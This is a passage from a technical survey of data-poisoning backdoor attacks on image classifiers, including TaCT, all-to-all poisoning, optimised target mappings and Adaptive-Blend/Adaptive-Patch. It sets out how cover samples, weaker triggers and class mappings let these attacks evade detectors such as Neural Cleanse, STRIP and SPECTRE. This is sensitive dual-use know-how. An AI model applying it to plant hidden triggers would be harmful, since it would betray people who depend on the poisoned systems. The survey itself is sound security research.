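Wang and colleagues had foreseen this problem. They called such backdoors "partial" and proposed searching for a separate pattern for every pair of source and target classes. This found the only backdoor they tried it on, which linked one pair of handwritten digits. On GTSRB, however, it would take 1,806 searches, where the original method needs 43. Wang and colleagues suggested reducing the number by testing groups of source classes and repeatedly dividing them, but Tang and colleagues object that the low recall makes this impossible. The recall figure comes from searches over all classes at once, so it doesn't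 show whether searches over smaller groups would fail. But if a trigger has to work on about half of the images for the search to find it, a group with one source class would have to shrink to about two classes before the search could succeed, and dividing would save few searches.

**STRIP** tests each input while the model is in use. It blends the input with many random clean images and measures the entropy of the model's predictions, which is low when they are consistent and confident. In an example by Gao and colleagues, the trigger makes the model classify any handwritten digit as a 7. The model still classifies an 8 with the trigger as a 7 when other digits are blended into it, while its prediction for a clean 8 varies with the blended digit.

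A TaCT backdoor needs both the box and a recognisable stop sign. Blending in another sign obscures the stop sign, so the prediction varies much as it does for a clean image. Tang and colleagues made the test easier for STRIP by blending only with images from the source class, which a real defender wouldn't know. At a threshold that caught 95% of triggered images, this reduced the false positive rate on GTSRB from 75.4% to 54.2%, which is still far too high to be useful. Even two stop signs can obscure each other's features when they overlap.

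Gao and colleagues had found a visible difference in entropy between clean and triggered images for their source-specific backdoor. In that test, seven of the ten classes were sources, so most of the blended images also came from source classes, which probably made the backdoor easier to detect. Gao and colleagues still concluded that STRIP is not effective against such triggers, because the defender would need examples of triggered images to use the difference.

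**SentiNet** (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) finds the region of a suspect input that most influenced the model's prediction, pastes it onto a set of clean images and counts how many receive the same label as the suspect input. A large region could change the labels just by covering the objects, so SentiNet also pastes noise in the same place and checks that the model remains confident. An ordinary trigger changes most of the labels, while a piece of a normal sign changes few.

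Most of the clean images come from outside the source class. Pasting TaCT's box onto them doesn't change their predicted labels, because the cover samples trained the model to classify such images normally. Tang and colleagues assumed that the defender had already located the trigger perfectly, and SentiNet still could not tell it from a harmless region. The failure therefore comes from the pasting test, not from locating the trigger.

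**Activation Clustering**, introduced in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), searches the training data for payload samples. For each label, it reduces the images' latent representations to ten dimensions and divides them into two clusters. A silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data, and a high score suggests that the class contains payload samples.

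This method depends less on trigger dominance than Tang and colleagues imply, because it needs only two distinct groups of samples, whatever makes them distinct. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues expected a payload sample to show the features of its source class together with the trigger. They also suggested that such samples stand out because they resemble their source class, which the model has learned to distinguish from the target class. Their tests included triggers on a single source class, such as stop signs with a sticker, and the clusters separated payload samples from clean ones almost perfectly.

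Under TaCT, the two groups overlapped enough that the silhouette scores of target classes no longer stood out from those of normal classes. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the loss of trigger dominance, but that explanation seems incomplete. If the trigger contributes less to the representation, a payload sample could instead end up near its source class, where clustering should still find it. The overlap was greatest for small triggers in the centre of the image, so the result also depends on the trigger's size and position. The number of payload samples may matter for other versions of the method, such as those that check for an unusually small cluster. An average GTSRB class has about 900 images, so 800 payload samples make up nearly half of the target class after poisoning, and such a check would be unlikely to detect them.

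The table gives each detector's false positive rate at a threshold where it detects 95% of attacks. The rate is measured over classes for Neural Cleanse and Activation Clustering, and over single images for STRIP and SentiNet.

| Detector | GTSRB, ordinary attack | GTSRB, TaCT | CIFAR-10, ordinary attack | CIFAR-10, TaCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.4% | 92.5% |
| STRIP | 1.8% | 75.4% | 0% | 21.6% |
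| SentiNet | 0.1% | 82.6% | 0% | 85.9% |
| Activation Clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |

A detector that guessed at random would have a false positive rate of 95% here. Neural Cleanse does no better than chance on GTSRB and little better on CIFAR-10, but STRIP and Activation Clustering remain fairly effective on CIFAR-10. Tang and colleagues attribute STRIP's better result on CIFAR-10 to its smaller number of classes. A random image comes from the source class one time in ten on CIFAR-10 but only about one time in 43 on GTSRB, so blending destroys the source features less often on CIFAR-10. The numbers of payload and cover samples also differed between the two data sets, which makes the results harder to compare.

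They also tried two model-repair methods on CIFAR-10. One reconstructs possible triggers with a generative model, and it reduced the attack success rate only from 76% to 74%. The other uses a copy of the model fine-tuned on noisy data, and it reduced the rate from 98% to 92%. None of these detectors or repair methods erases normal functionality as BaDExpert or confusion training does, so their failure is little evidence of whether a TaCT backdoor would survive erasure.

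### What the attacker gives up

A TaCT trigger does not work on every input, which is consistent with Chou and colleagues' earlier claim that an attack could evade SentiNet only by giving up a trigger that works on random images. For some purposes this limitation hardly matters. Tang and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that mistakes a crooked system administrator for the chief executive when he wears the trigger. The administrator doesn't need the trigger to work for his colleagues, and a trigger that worked for everyone could expose the backdoor if one of them happened to wear something similar.

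Because of this restriction, a tester has to measure TaCT's success rate on source-class images alone and report a separate figure for triggered images from other classes. Suppose a CIFAR-10 model has one source class, and the trigger sends 98% of that class's 1,000 test images to the target, along with 5% of the 8,000 images from the other non-target classes. The attack success rate over all 9,000 images is only about 15%, so a defence that did nothing would count as successful by the 20% standard that Xie and colleagues use.

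The attacker also needs to control more of the training data, because the cover samples must come from classes other than the source. Gao and colleagues point out that this can be difficult in federated learning, where participants train a shared model on their own data and cannot alter the classes that others hold.

Even with cover samples, the trigger may also work on inputs from outside its source classes. *T-Backdoor* (2026) attacked spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses, with triggers hidden in the timing or rate of the input events. On a version of CIFAR-10 recorded with an event camera, and with three source classes, the attack succeeded on 79% to 84% of triggered source-class inputs. However, it also took effect on 27% to 41% of triggered inputs from other classes, and the paper concludes that the training method needs further changes before this source-specific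 attack works well.

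## All-to-all poisoning: a target that changes with the true class

TaCT makes a trigger work on some classes and not on others. In all-to-all poisoning, the trigger works on every class, but the label it produces depends on the class of the image. The attacker chooses a function g that gives each class its own target, and the finished model should follow the rule

f(triggered x) = g(y(x)) for every x

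where y(x) is again the true class. The usual choice moves each class to the next one in the list, g(i) = (i + 1) mod C, where C is the number of classes and the numbering starts at 0. On CIFAR-10 this gives:

| True class | Output without trigger | Output with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | Airplane | Automobile |
| Automobile | Automobile | Bird |
| Bird | Bird | Cat |
| Cat | Cat | Deer |
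| Deer | Deer | Dog |
| Dog | Dog | Frog |
| Frog | Frog | Horse |
| Horse | Horse | Ship |
| Ship | Ship | Truck |
| Truck | Truck | Airplane |

With 150 payload samples, the attacker could take 15 images from each class, stamp the same patch on all of them and shift each label by one class. The attacker can also add cover samples, but the basic scheme doesn't need them, because a model that learned "patch means ship" would be wrong on 135 of the 150 payload samples.

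When Xie and colleagues tested BaDExpert against all-to-all poisoning, they moved each class one place back instead, g(i) = (i − 1) mod C. BaDExpert's own mislabelling moves labels one place forward, so the expert learns to label frogs as horses. If the attack also made the backdoored model label triggered frogs as horses, the expert could match that prediction just because it had learned the wrong label for frogs, and the detector might look good even if erasure had destroyed the backdoor. Moving the attack's labels backwards avoids this problem.

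### The original experiment

Gu and colleagues introduced the scheme in 2017 with a small network that classified handwritten digits from MNIST with 99.5% accuracy. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small bright pattern in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. They copied randomly chosen training images with the trigger added, changed each copy's label from i to i + 1, and retrained the network with these copies included in the training set. Their attacker trained the model, and some of their attacks required changing the step size or batch size for training to converge.

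The backdoored network gave the intended wrong label to 99.44% of triggered digits. Its error rate on clean digits was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network without a backdoor. Each of the 90 attacks that turned one digit into one other digit failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images. The all-to-all attack failed on 0.56%, at least six times as often.

Gu and colleagues explain the attack with an imaginary system of three networks. One classifies digits normally, the second is a copy with its labels shifted by one, and the third detects the trigger and selects which answer to return. A real attacker cannot add networks, because the user specifies the architecture, so one network has to do all three jobs. It could use separate sets of digit-recognising features for normal and backdoored classification, or one shared set. With separate sets, the backdoor might survive the loss of normal functionality.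 A shared set seems more likely, since both kinds of classification need the same information until the last step, but the experiment doesn't settle this.

### Why a fixed push cannot produce this attack

A TaCT backdoor can work by adding a fixed amount to each class's score on every image, as in the earlier example with stop and yield signs. An all-to-all backdoor cannot. Suppose that the trigger adds b(i) to the score of class i, whatever the image shows. Take a frog image that the model classifies correctly without the trigger and as a horse with it. Before the trigger appears, "frog" has a higher score than "horse", so the trigger must add more to "horse" than to "frog":

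b(horse) > b(frog)

For the same reason, b(ship) > b(horse), b(truck) > b(ship) and b(airplane) > b(truck). Continuing through the list gives b(frog) > b(dog). Together, these inequalities imply that b(frog) is greater than itself, so no set of fixed amounts can satisfy them.

The argument also rules out a trigger that shifts every image's latent representation by the same amount, because a linear last layer would turn that shift into fixed additions to the scores. The trigger's effect must therefore already depend on the image's content before the last layer, which is a stronger dependence than TaCT requires. This doesn't prove that erasure would remove the backdoor, because the network might have a second set of features for recognising classes, which erasure would leave intact.

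### Class recognition limits the attack success rate

A single-target backdoor can succeed on images that the model cannot recognise. For example, *WaNet* (2021), an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, had an attack success rate (ASR) near 100% on CIFAR-10 with a clean accuracy of 94.15%. An all-to-all backdoor works only if the model recognises the true class. Suppose the target is "horse" for frogs and "deer" for cats. If the model mistakes a triggered frog for a cat, it will probably return "deer", and the attack fails. The ASR should therefore be roughly limited by how accurately the model recognises the true class of triggered images.

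This limit is inferred from the attack's rule, but published figures fit it. The largest set of figures is in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026.

| Experiment | Clean accuracy | ASR, one target | ASR, all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, MNIST | 99.5% | at least 99.9% | 99.4% |
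| Xie and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | about 94% | 100% | 89.1% |
| Wang, Tian and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 97.4% | 86.7% |

The clean accuracies for CIFAR-10 are approximate. Xie and colleagues do not give the accuracy of their all-to-all model, so the table uses the typical value for their other poisoned models. The 91.7% figure is for a model without a backdoor.

The per-digit results in the BadNets experiment also fit. The digit 9 had the highest error rate both with and without the trigger, and the two error rates correlate at about 0.74 across all ten digits. This is weak evidence, because even the highest rate corresponds to only about ten test images.

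The type of trigger also seems to matter. In a test with five target classes, Wang, Tian and colleagues found that triggers covering small areas succeeded about 90% of the time, while triggers blended into the whole image stayed below 80% at the same poisoning rate. They suggest that whole-image triggers obscure the features the model needs to recognise the class.

The all-to-all attack is also limited by how few samples the model has for learning each rule. When only 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 training set was poisoned, the single-target attack still reached 87.8%, but the all-to-all attack reached only 43.8%. At that rate, the model can learn the single-target rule from all 100 payload samples, but has only about ten for each of the ten all-to-all rules. A tester can separate poor recognition from poor learning of the rules by checking which test images the model classifies correctly without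 the trigger. If recognition is the main limit, most of the attack's failures should be on images that the model also misclassifies when they are clean.

Anything that damages the model's ability to recognise classes should lower the ASR of an all-to-all attack, even if the model still responds to the trigger. A low ASR after defence is therefore hard to interpret without the clean accuracy.

### Defences that look for one target class

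Neural Cleanse flags a label if its reconstructed trigger pattern is unusually small. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) sets out the test it uses. The anomaly index is

index = |smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 · MAD)

where MAD is the median absolute deviation, meaning the median distance of the ten sizes from their own median. An index above 2 marks the model as probably backdoored.

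Suppose that the patterns for nine CIFAR-10 labels have sizes 38, 40, 41, 42, 43, 44, 45, 46 and 48, and the tenth label is the target of a single-target attack with a pattern of size 9. The median is 42.5 and the MAD is 2.5, so the tenth label's index is 33.5/3.7, or about 9. Under an all-to-all attack, the patch makes the model classify only frogs as horses, so a pattern that turns every class into "horse" has to be much larger than the patch, and the same is true of every other label. If the tenth size is now 39, the smallest of the ten sizes is 38 and its index is about 1.2, so Neural Cleanse classifies the model as clean.

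Measurements by Wang, Tian and colleagues are consistent with this. With one target, the target's pattern was far smaller than the others, but with several targets, all the patterns were similar in size. An earlier paper, *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019), also tested Neural Cleanse on models with backdoors for all classes. The highest anomaly index in four tests was 1.80, and Neural Cleanse flagged no label.

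The slower search over each pair of source and target classes might still work, because adding the patch to an image of a frog is enough to make the model predict "horse". On CIFAR-10, ten of the 90 pairs should then have unusually small patterns.

Activation Clustering has a similar weakness. It looks for labels whose images split unusually well into two clusters, but all-to-all poisoning spreads the payload samples evenly across labels, so no label should stand out. The version that Xie and colleagues used for comparison flags only the label with the best-fitting clusters, so even if it divided that class perfectly, it would find only about a tenth of the payload samples.

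The clusters may well remain. The payload samples labelled "horse" are all frogs with a patch, so they could still form a group apart from real horses, and a method that judged each class separately might find them. This prediction is based on how clustering works and needs testing.

BaDExpert compares two models' answers on one input at a time, so it doesn't need to identify a target class. It reached an AUROC of 95.5% against all-to-all poisoning.

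### Six defences against several targets

Wang, Tian and colleagues treat single-target and all-to-all attacks as the two ends of a range. In their all-to-X (A2X) attack, the attacker divides the source classes into X groups and gives each group its own target class, using the same trigger for all of them. With X = 1 this is a single-target attack, and with X equal to the number of classes it is all-to-all. The attacker supplies poisoned data but does not control training.

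They first tested mappings that earlier attacks had used, which were the one-place shift for X = 10 and random mappings for smaller X. They used CIFAR-10, a white patch of 3 by 3 pixels and a poisoning rate of 5%. Besides Neural Cleanse, Anti-Backdoor Learning and Fine-Pruning, they chose three defences:

- The Victim and the Beneficiary (V&B) uses a poisoned model to help train a clean one, and relies on the network learning payload samples faster than clean samples.
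- IBD-PSC amplifies some of the model's internal parameters and looks for inputs whose predictions do not change.
- SCALE-UP does the same with the input's pixel values.

The table gives the mean ASR over five runs, as Wang, Tian and colleagues report it.

| Defence | X = 1 | X = 2 | X = 5 | X = 8 | X = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 89.2% | 87.6% | 87.4% | 86.7% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 2.0% | 86.0% | 78.4% | 81.2% | 79.0% |
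| V&B | 0.7% | 4.6% | 58.9% | 85.7% | 85.4% |
| IBD-PSC | 0.6% | 5.9% | 43.0% | 51.6% | 72.5% |
| SCALE-UP | 12.1% | 46.6% | 53.9% | 68.8% | 73.3% |
| Neural Cleanse | 6.0% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 87.8% | 86.4% |
| Fine-Pruning | 1.3% | 79.3% | 71.5% | 47.1% | 5.8% |

All six defences succeed against one target, and most fail against several. The failure of Anti-Backdoor Learning matters most for isolation, because that defence relies on the network learning the backdoor first. With one target, the training curves show the loss on payload samples falling rapidly at the start. As the number of targets grew, the difference from clean samples disappeared, and with ten targets the payload samples had the higher loss. The defence failed because the network could no longer learn the backdoor as an easy shortcut. None of the six defences deliberately erases normal functionality, so the table does not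 test the approach of BaDExpert or confusion training.

Fine-Pruning's results are harder to explain. The defence removes neurons on the assumption that the backdoor uses different ones from normal classification. Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that this fails with several targets because the model must first recognise the original class, much as it does for a clean image. If so, Fine-Pruning should do worse as the number of targets grows. Instead, the mean ASR after Fine-Pruning fell from 79.3% with two targets to 5.8% with ten. With eight targets, results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 40 points. Pruning may have damaged class recognition, and the backdoor with it. The paper doesn't report clean accuracy after the defence, so we can't tell whether Fine-Pruning removed the backdoor or broke the model.

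IBD-PSC and SCALE-UP normally screen inputs to a finished model, but here they selected 1% of the training samples for the model to unlearn. Their failure at this task doesn't show how well they would detect triggered inputs at inference time.

An attacker can also reach several targets by using a different trigger for each one, so the true class doesn't matter. IBD-PSC kept the ASR of such an attack below 40% for every number of targets, while the single-trigger attack reached 72.5% with ten targets. Having many targets is therefore not enough to explain the failure. The single-trigger attack was probably harder to remove because the model had to combine the trigger with the class.

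### Choosing targets that are easier to learn

The second part of the study tries to raise the ASR by choosing better mappings. The attacker trains a model of their own, averages its internal features over each class's images, and uses the distances between these averages in two steps:

1. Put similar classes into the same group. A network can recognise "cat or dog" more easily than "dog or truck".
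2. Give each group a target that is far from it, choosing the combination with the greatest total distance. Sending cats and dogs to "truck" should be easier to learn than sending them to "bird", because birds share more features with cats and dogs.

With ten targets on CIFAR-10, every group contains one class, so only the second step can help. One mapping the method produced swaps airplane with dog, automobile with deer, bird with truck, cat with ship, and frog with horse. Four of the five swaps pair an animal with a vehicle.

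The new mappings increased the ASR most when each target had several source classes:

| Data set | Number of targets | Average gain in ASR (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 / 5 / 10 | 5.2 / 9.2 / 5.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 / 50 / 100 | 25.8 / 17.5 / 5.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20 / 100 / 200 | 22.0 / 14.0 / 6.4 |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and Tiny-ImageNet has 200. The averages cover a range of poisoning rates but exclude the lowest rate on Tiny-ImageNet, where neither the old nor the new mappings worked. With five targets and 0.2% poisoning on CIFAR-10, the ASR rose from 50.7% to about 73%. Clean accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the clean model's.

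Grouping similar classes accounts for most of the improvement when there are few targets. On CIFAR-100 with 20 targets, replacing the groups with random ones lowered ASR by 23.8 points, while assigning the targets at random lowered it by only 0.8. This supports the idea that class recognition is the difficult part of the attack, since more recognisable groups make the backdoor easier to learn. The evidence for choosing distant targets is weaker. Across all-to-all mappings on CIFAR-10, the correlation between distance and ASR was 0.42, which the paper describes as not statistically significant.

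The new mappings also usually left a higher ASR after defence. Wang, Tian and colleagues compared them with the older ones at three poisoning rates and four values of X, under all six defences, and the new mapping did better in 58 of 72 cases. The results for ten targets at the lowest and highest of these rates were:

| Defence | 0.2% poison, old | 0.2% poison, new | 0.6% poison, old | 0.6% poison, new |
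|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 2.3% | 0.7% | 44.1% | 61.7% |
| V&B | 13.6% | 56.7% | 84.1% | 84.8% |
| IBD-PSC | 35.0% | 45.7% | 63.9% | 67.5% |
| SCALE-UP | 37.9% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 66.5% |
| Neural Cleanse | 40.9% | 55.5% | 68.1% | 72.5% |
| Fine-Pruning | 23.1% | 47.4% | 44.6% | 50.9% |

Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Under Neural Cleanse at 0.6%, for example, the gain is 4.4 points and both standard deviations are above 10. Anti-Backdoor Learning also worked at the lowest poisoning rate, where it left an ASR below 4% for every number of targets, so an attacker seems to need more payload samples to defeat it.

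The attacker doesn't need to know how the victim will train. When Wang, Tian and colleagues chose the mapping with a different network architecture or optimiser from the victim's, the ASR changed by at most 3.3 points. But the attacker does need data to measure the distances between classes. These tests used the same data set for both models, so they don't show how well the mapping would work for an attacker who has only a few images, or images from another source.

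## Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch: correctly labelled triggers and weaker training triggers

Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch send every triggered image to a single target class, as an ordinary backdoor does, whereas TaCT and all-to-all poisoning tie the attacker's label to the image's true class. Qi and colleagues designed both adaptive attacks in their 2022 paper on latent separability to hide payload samples from defences that search the training data for clusters. Unlike earlier attacks that suppressed latent separation, these require the attacker only to poison the data, not to control the training process.

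### How defences use latent separation

In a clustering defence, the defender trains a model on the suspect data, computes the latent representation of every training image and examines one label at a time. If "airplane" is the target label, its images should form two groups, one of payload samples and one of real airplanes, while the images with any other label should form only one. The defender deletes the suspicious group and trains a new model on the rest.

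**Spectral Signatures** looks for the direction in which the representations vary most. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each image with a certain label the outlier score

score = ((r − r̄) · v)²

where r is the image's representation, r̄ is the mean for that label and v is the direction of greatest variation. The defender deletes the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the number of poisoned samples they expect. This works if the payload samples lie so far from the clean images that they account for most of the variation, because v then points towards them. Tran and colleagues prove that some threshold puts less than a share ε of each group on the wrong side if

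‖μ_clean − μ_payload‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Here ε is the share of payload samples among the images with that label, the two μ are the group means, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. With 150 payload samples and 5,000 clean images, ε is about 2.9%, and the formula requires the means to be about 14σ apart. With 1,000 payload samples, 6σ is enough. The method can succeed with a smaller gap, but the formula shows why payload samples are easier to find when there are more of them.

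**SPECTRE** deals with cases where the clean images vary more in some other direction, which hides the payload samples from Spectral Signatures. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, first reduce the representations to fewer dimensions. They then estimate the mean and covariance of the clean images with a method that tolerates some poisoned samples, and rescale the data so that clean images vary equally in all directions. Any direction with extra variance after this step is suspicious. The outlier score of a rescaled representation h is

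score = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ − I) / (‖Σ‖ − 1))

where Σ is the covariance of the rescaled data, ‖Σ‖ is its largest variance in any direction and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. At α = 0 all directions count equally, and at very large α only the most suspicious direction counts. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4. SPECTRE then picks the one label with the highest average score and deletes images only from that label.

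The rescaling can make a large difference. In one CIFAR-10 test by Hayase and colleagues, with 250 payload samples and a single-pixel trigger, the ASR was 88.0% after Spectral Signatures and 0.1% after SPECTRE.

Activation Clustering always divides a label's images into two clusters, so it needs a rule for deciding whether to delete one. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the method, found that clean classes split into roughly equal halves, while payload samples formed a smaller cluster. The version that Qi and colleagues tested deletes any cluster with less than 35% of the label's images. If the images split by some other difference, such as their backgrounds, both clusters may contain at least 35%, and the filter then deletes nothing.

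A clustering defence can also fail even when the attacker doesn't try to evade it. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training set poisoned. Activation Clustering flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of five runs, and the spectral score had an AUROC of 54.5%, close to chance. If all the payload samples had the same target class, they would have been about as numerous as its clean images, and so hardly outliers.

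### Two explanations and the design they led to

Qi and colleagues offer two heuristic explanations for latent separation. In the first, which resembles the trigger dominance that Tang and colleagues described, the network learns a trigger signal that overwhelms the rest of the picture, and only payload samples contain that signal. In the second, the network learns the trigger as a separate shortcut to the label, so it doesn't need to represent a triggered frog and a real airplane similarly, even though both are labelled airplane.

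The attacks therefore try to weaken the signal and to connect the backdoor with the normal task. The attacker adds the trigger to images drawn at random from all classes and labels each one by the rule

label = t, with probability 1 − η

label = y(x), with probability η

where t is the target and y(x) is the image's true class. Images that keep their true label are cover samples, which Qi and colleagues call regularization samples. They call η the conservatism ratio. At η = 1/2 there is one cover sample for every payload sample, and at η = 2/3 there are two.

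A triggered frog in the training set may have the label "airplane" or "frog", and neither the trigger nor the class determines which. A network that predicted "airplane" for every triggered image would misclassify the correctly labelled cover samples. To fit every label, the network also has to use details of the individual pictures. Qi and colleagues expect the resulting representations to mix trigger and picture content more evenly.

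Cover samples also make the backdoor less reliable, so the attacker uses a weaker trigger in training than at test time. A simplified model shows why this helps. Suppose the network scores "frog" 6 points higher than "airplane" on a clean frog, and the training trigger adds a fixed amount to the "airplane" score. With η = 1/2, triggered frogs are labelled "frog" and "airplane" equally often, so the best compromise is to add 6 points, which makes the two scores equal. If the test trigger is twice as strong and its effect grows in proportion, it adds 12 points, and the network classifies the frog as an airplane. The simplified model ignores that a real network can also memorise the labels of individual training images, but it shows that the attack could work with a trigger that has the same effect on every image.

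The attacker also varies the trigger between poisoned images so that the payload samples are less likely to form a compact cluster in the latent space.

### The attacks as published

**Adaptive-Blend** uses the same Hello Kitty cartoon as the ordinary Blend attack. Qi and colleagues cut the cartoon into a grid of 16 pieces and blend a random 8 of them into each poisoned image at α = 0.15. There are 12,870 possible combinations, so few training images contain exactly the same trigger. At test time the attacker blends in the whole cartoon at α = 0.2, which adds about 2.7 times as much of the trigger over the whole image as in training. With η = 1/2, the main CIFAR-10 experiment has 150 payload samples and 150 cover samples.

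**Adaptive-Patch** uses four different patches. Each poisoned image has one patch at 20% to 50% opacity, and each test image has two at full opacity. Patches usually cause stronger latent separation than blended pictures, so Qi and colleagues set η to 2/3, which gives 150 payload samples and 300 cover samples.

Chen, Liu and colleagues had already used weaker training triggers in their 2017 work on blended triggers, to make poisoned images less noticeable to a human inspector. Qi and colleagues use them mainly to offset the effect of the cover samples.

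### Results on CIFAR-10

Qi and colleagues compared the two attacks with six others, each with 150 payload samples, and averaged the results over three runs. Two of the six are new to this report. ISSBA hides a different faint pattern in each image, and the clean-label attack puts the trigger on altered images of the target class, so their labels look correct. The defences were the three above and SCAn, the TaCT paper's defence, which checks whether a class is better described as one group or two. The table gives the share of payload samples that each defence removed, and the ASR after retraining on the data that SPECTRE left.

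| Attack | ASR, no defence | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | ASR after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 99.9% | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Blend | 89.0% | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| ISSBA | 95.3% | 63.5% | 0% | 91.8% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Dynamic | 97.5% | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% | 7.7% |
| Clean-label | 93.6% | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% | 1.6% |
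| TaCT | 96.5% | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% | 100% | 1.7% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 76.5% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 97.5% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 94.8% |

SPECTRE gives the clearest contrast, since it removed at least 96% of the payload samples of every other attack. Activation Clustering and SCAn are less informative about Adaptive-Blend because they also missed every payload sample of plain Blend. The comparison somewhat favours the defences, because Qi and colleagues trained models with and without data augmentation (random image flips and crops) and reported whichever result was better for the defender.

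Clean accuracy was 91.6% for Adaptive-Blend and 91.5% for Adaptive-Patch, compared with 92.0% without poison. But Adaptive-Blend's lower ASR is a real disadvantage for the attacker, since plain Blend succeeded on 89.0% of images with the same number of payload samples.

The adaptive attacks also used more triggered images in total, so Qi and colleagues repeated the test with 300 payload samples for the ordinary attacks except TaCT, which already had 150 cover samples. SPECTRE still removed at least 98.7% of these payload samples.

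Qi and colleagues measured latent separation directly with a silhouette score. For each image, let a be its average distance to images in its own group and b its average distance to the other group. The score is the average of

(b − a) / max(a, b)

with the true division into payload and clean samples. It was between 0.26 and 0.47 for the six ordinary attacks, but only 0.11 for Adaptive-Blend and 0.09 for Adaptive-Patch. The groups did not merge completely. When Qi and colleagues used the true labels to find the plane that best divided them, the payload samples still had a visibly different distribution from the clean images.

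### Which parts of the design matter

Adaptive-Blend adds cover samples and weaker, varied triggers to plain Blend. Qi and colleagues removed each addition in turn and ran SPECTRE again:

| Version | ASR, no defence | Payload removed | ASR after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Blend | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Cover samples only | 52.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Weaker, varied triggers only | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
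| Both | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |

Using only cover samples hides most of the payload samples but makes the attack much less successful. Using only weaker, varied triggers does not reduce the attack success rate (ASR), but SPECTRE then removes two thirds of the payload samples, leaving about 49, which is too few to keep the backdoor working well.

Tests with other triggers also suggest that varying the trigger is not enough. Hayase and colleagues tested attacks that put one of several pixels on each payload sample and combined all the pixels at test time, and SPECTRE removed those backdoors almost completely. Qi and colleagues later added cover samples to an attack of this kind, and the share of payload samples that SPECTRE removed fell from 64.0% to 10.0%. They also ran Adaptive-Patch without its cover samples, and SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the payload samples, compared with none when the cover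 samples were present.

More cover samples make Adaptive-Blend harder to detect but less effective. With 150 payload samples throughout, the results were:

| Cover samples | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 | 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, no defence | 89.0% | 86.5% | 83.9% | 76.5% | 74.1% | 65.6% | 56.5% |
| Payload removed | 67.3% | 45.3% | 37.1% | 6.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ASR after SPECTRE | 9.1% | 29.2% | 37.9% | 69.0% | 78.2% | 57.9% | 62.8% |

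With 200 or 450 cover samples, the ASR was 4 to 6 points higher after SPECTRE than before. SPECTRE deleted no payload samples in those cases, so these increases are probably random variation between training runs. Other differences of that size in the table may be random too.

### The attack needs a moderate number of payload samples

Adaptive-Blend works only within a limited range of poisoning rates. Its ASR was 18.1% with 50 payload samples and 58.2% with 100. Adaptive-Patch needed less poison, reaching 75.1% with 50. When Qi and colleagues increased the number of payload samples to 1,000, with cover samples in proportion, both attacks became much easier to detect, because with that many examples the network learns a strong signal for the trigger despite the cover samples. However, a low poisoning rate doesn't hide an ordinary attack. SPECTRE still removed 84.0% of the payload samples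 when plain Blend used only 50.

The poisoning rate may explain why later papers disagree about how well clustering works against Adaptive-Blend. Qi and colleagues found that SCAn detected none of the attack's poisoned samples on CIFAR-10, but *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports that it detected 99.2% of them on one dataset, with a false positive rate of 1.15% and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 94.7%. These figures imply that about 10% of the training set was poisoned, compared with 0.6% in the original attack, even counting cover samples.

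*PSBD* (2024) used a poisoning rate of 1% on CIFAR-10, and SCAn again found nothing. SPECTRE found 75.3% of the poisoned samples but also flagged 14.4% of the clean ones. Raising the poisoning rate to strengthen the backdoor is therefore likely to make the attack easier for clustering defences to detect.

### Results on other data and networks

The results on GTSRB are less clear. Qi and colleagues set payload samples at 0.3% of the training set for Blend, TaCT and Adaptive-Blend, and at 0.5% for the two patch attacks. The table again gives the share of payload samples that each defence removed.

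| Attack | ASR, no defence | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 99.5% | 100% | 97.7% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Blend | 86.4% | 70.9% | 84.8% | 0% | 0% |
| TaCT | 100% | 97.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 82.2% | 43.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 63.1% | 74.4% | 0% | 35.6% | 0% |

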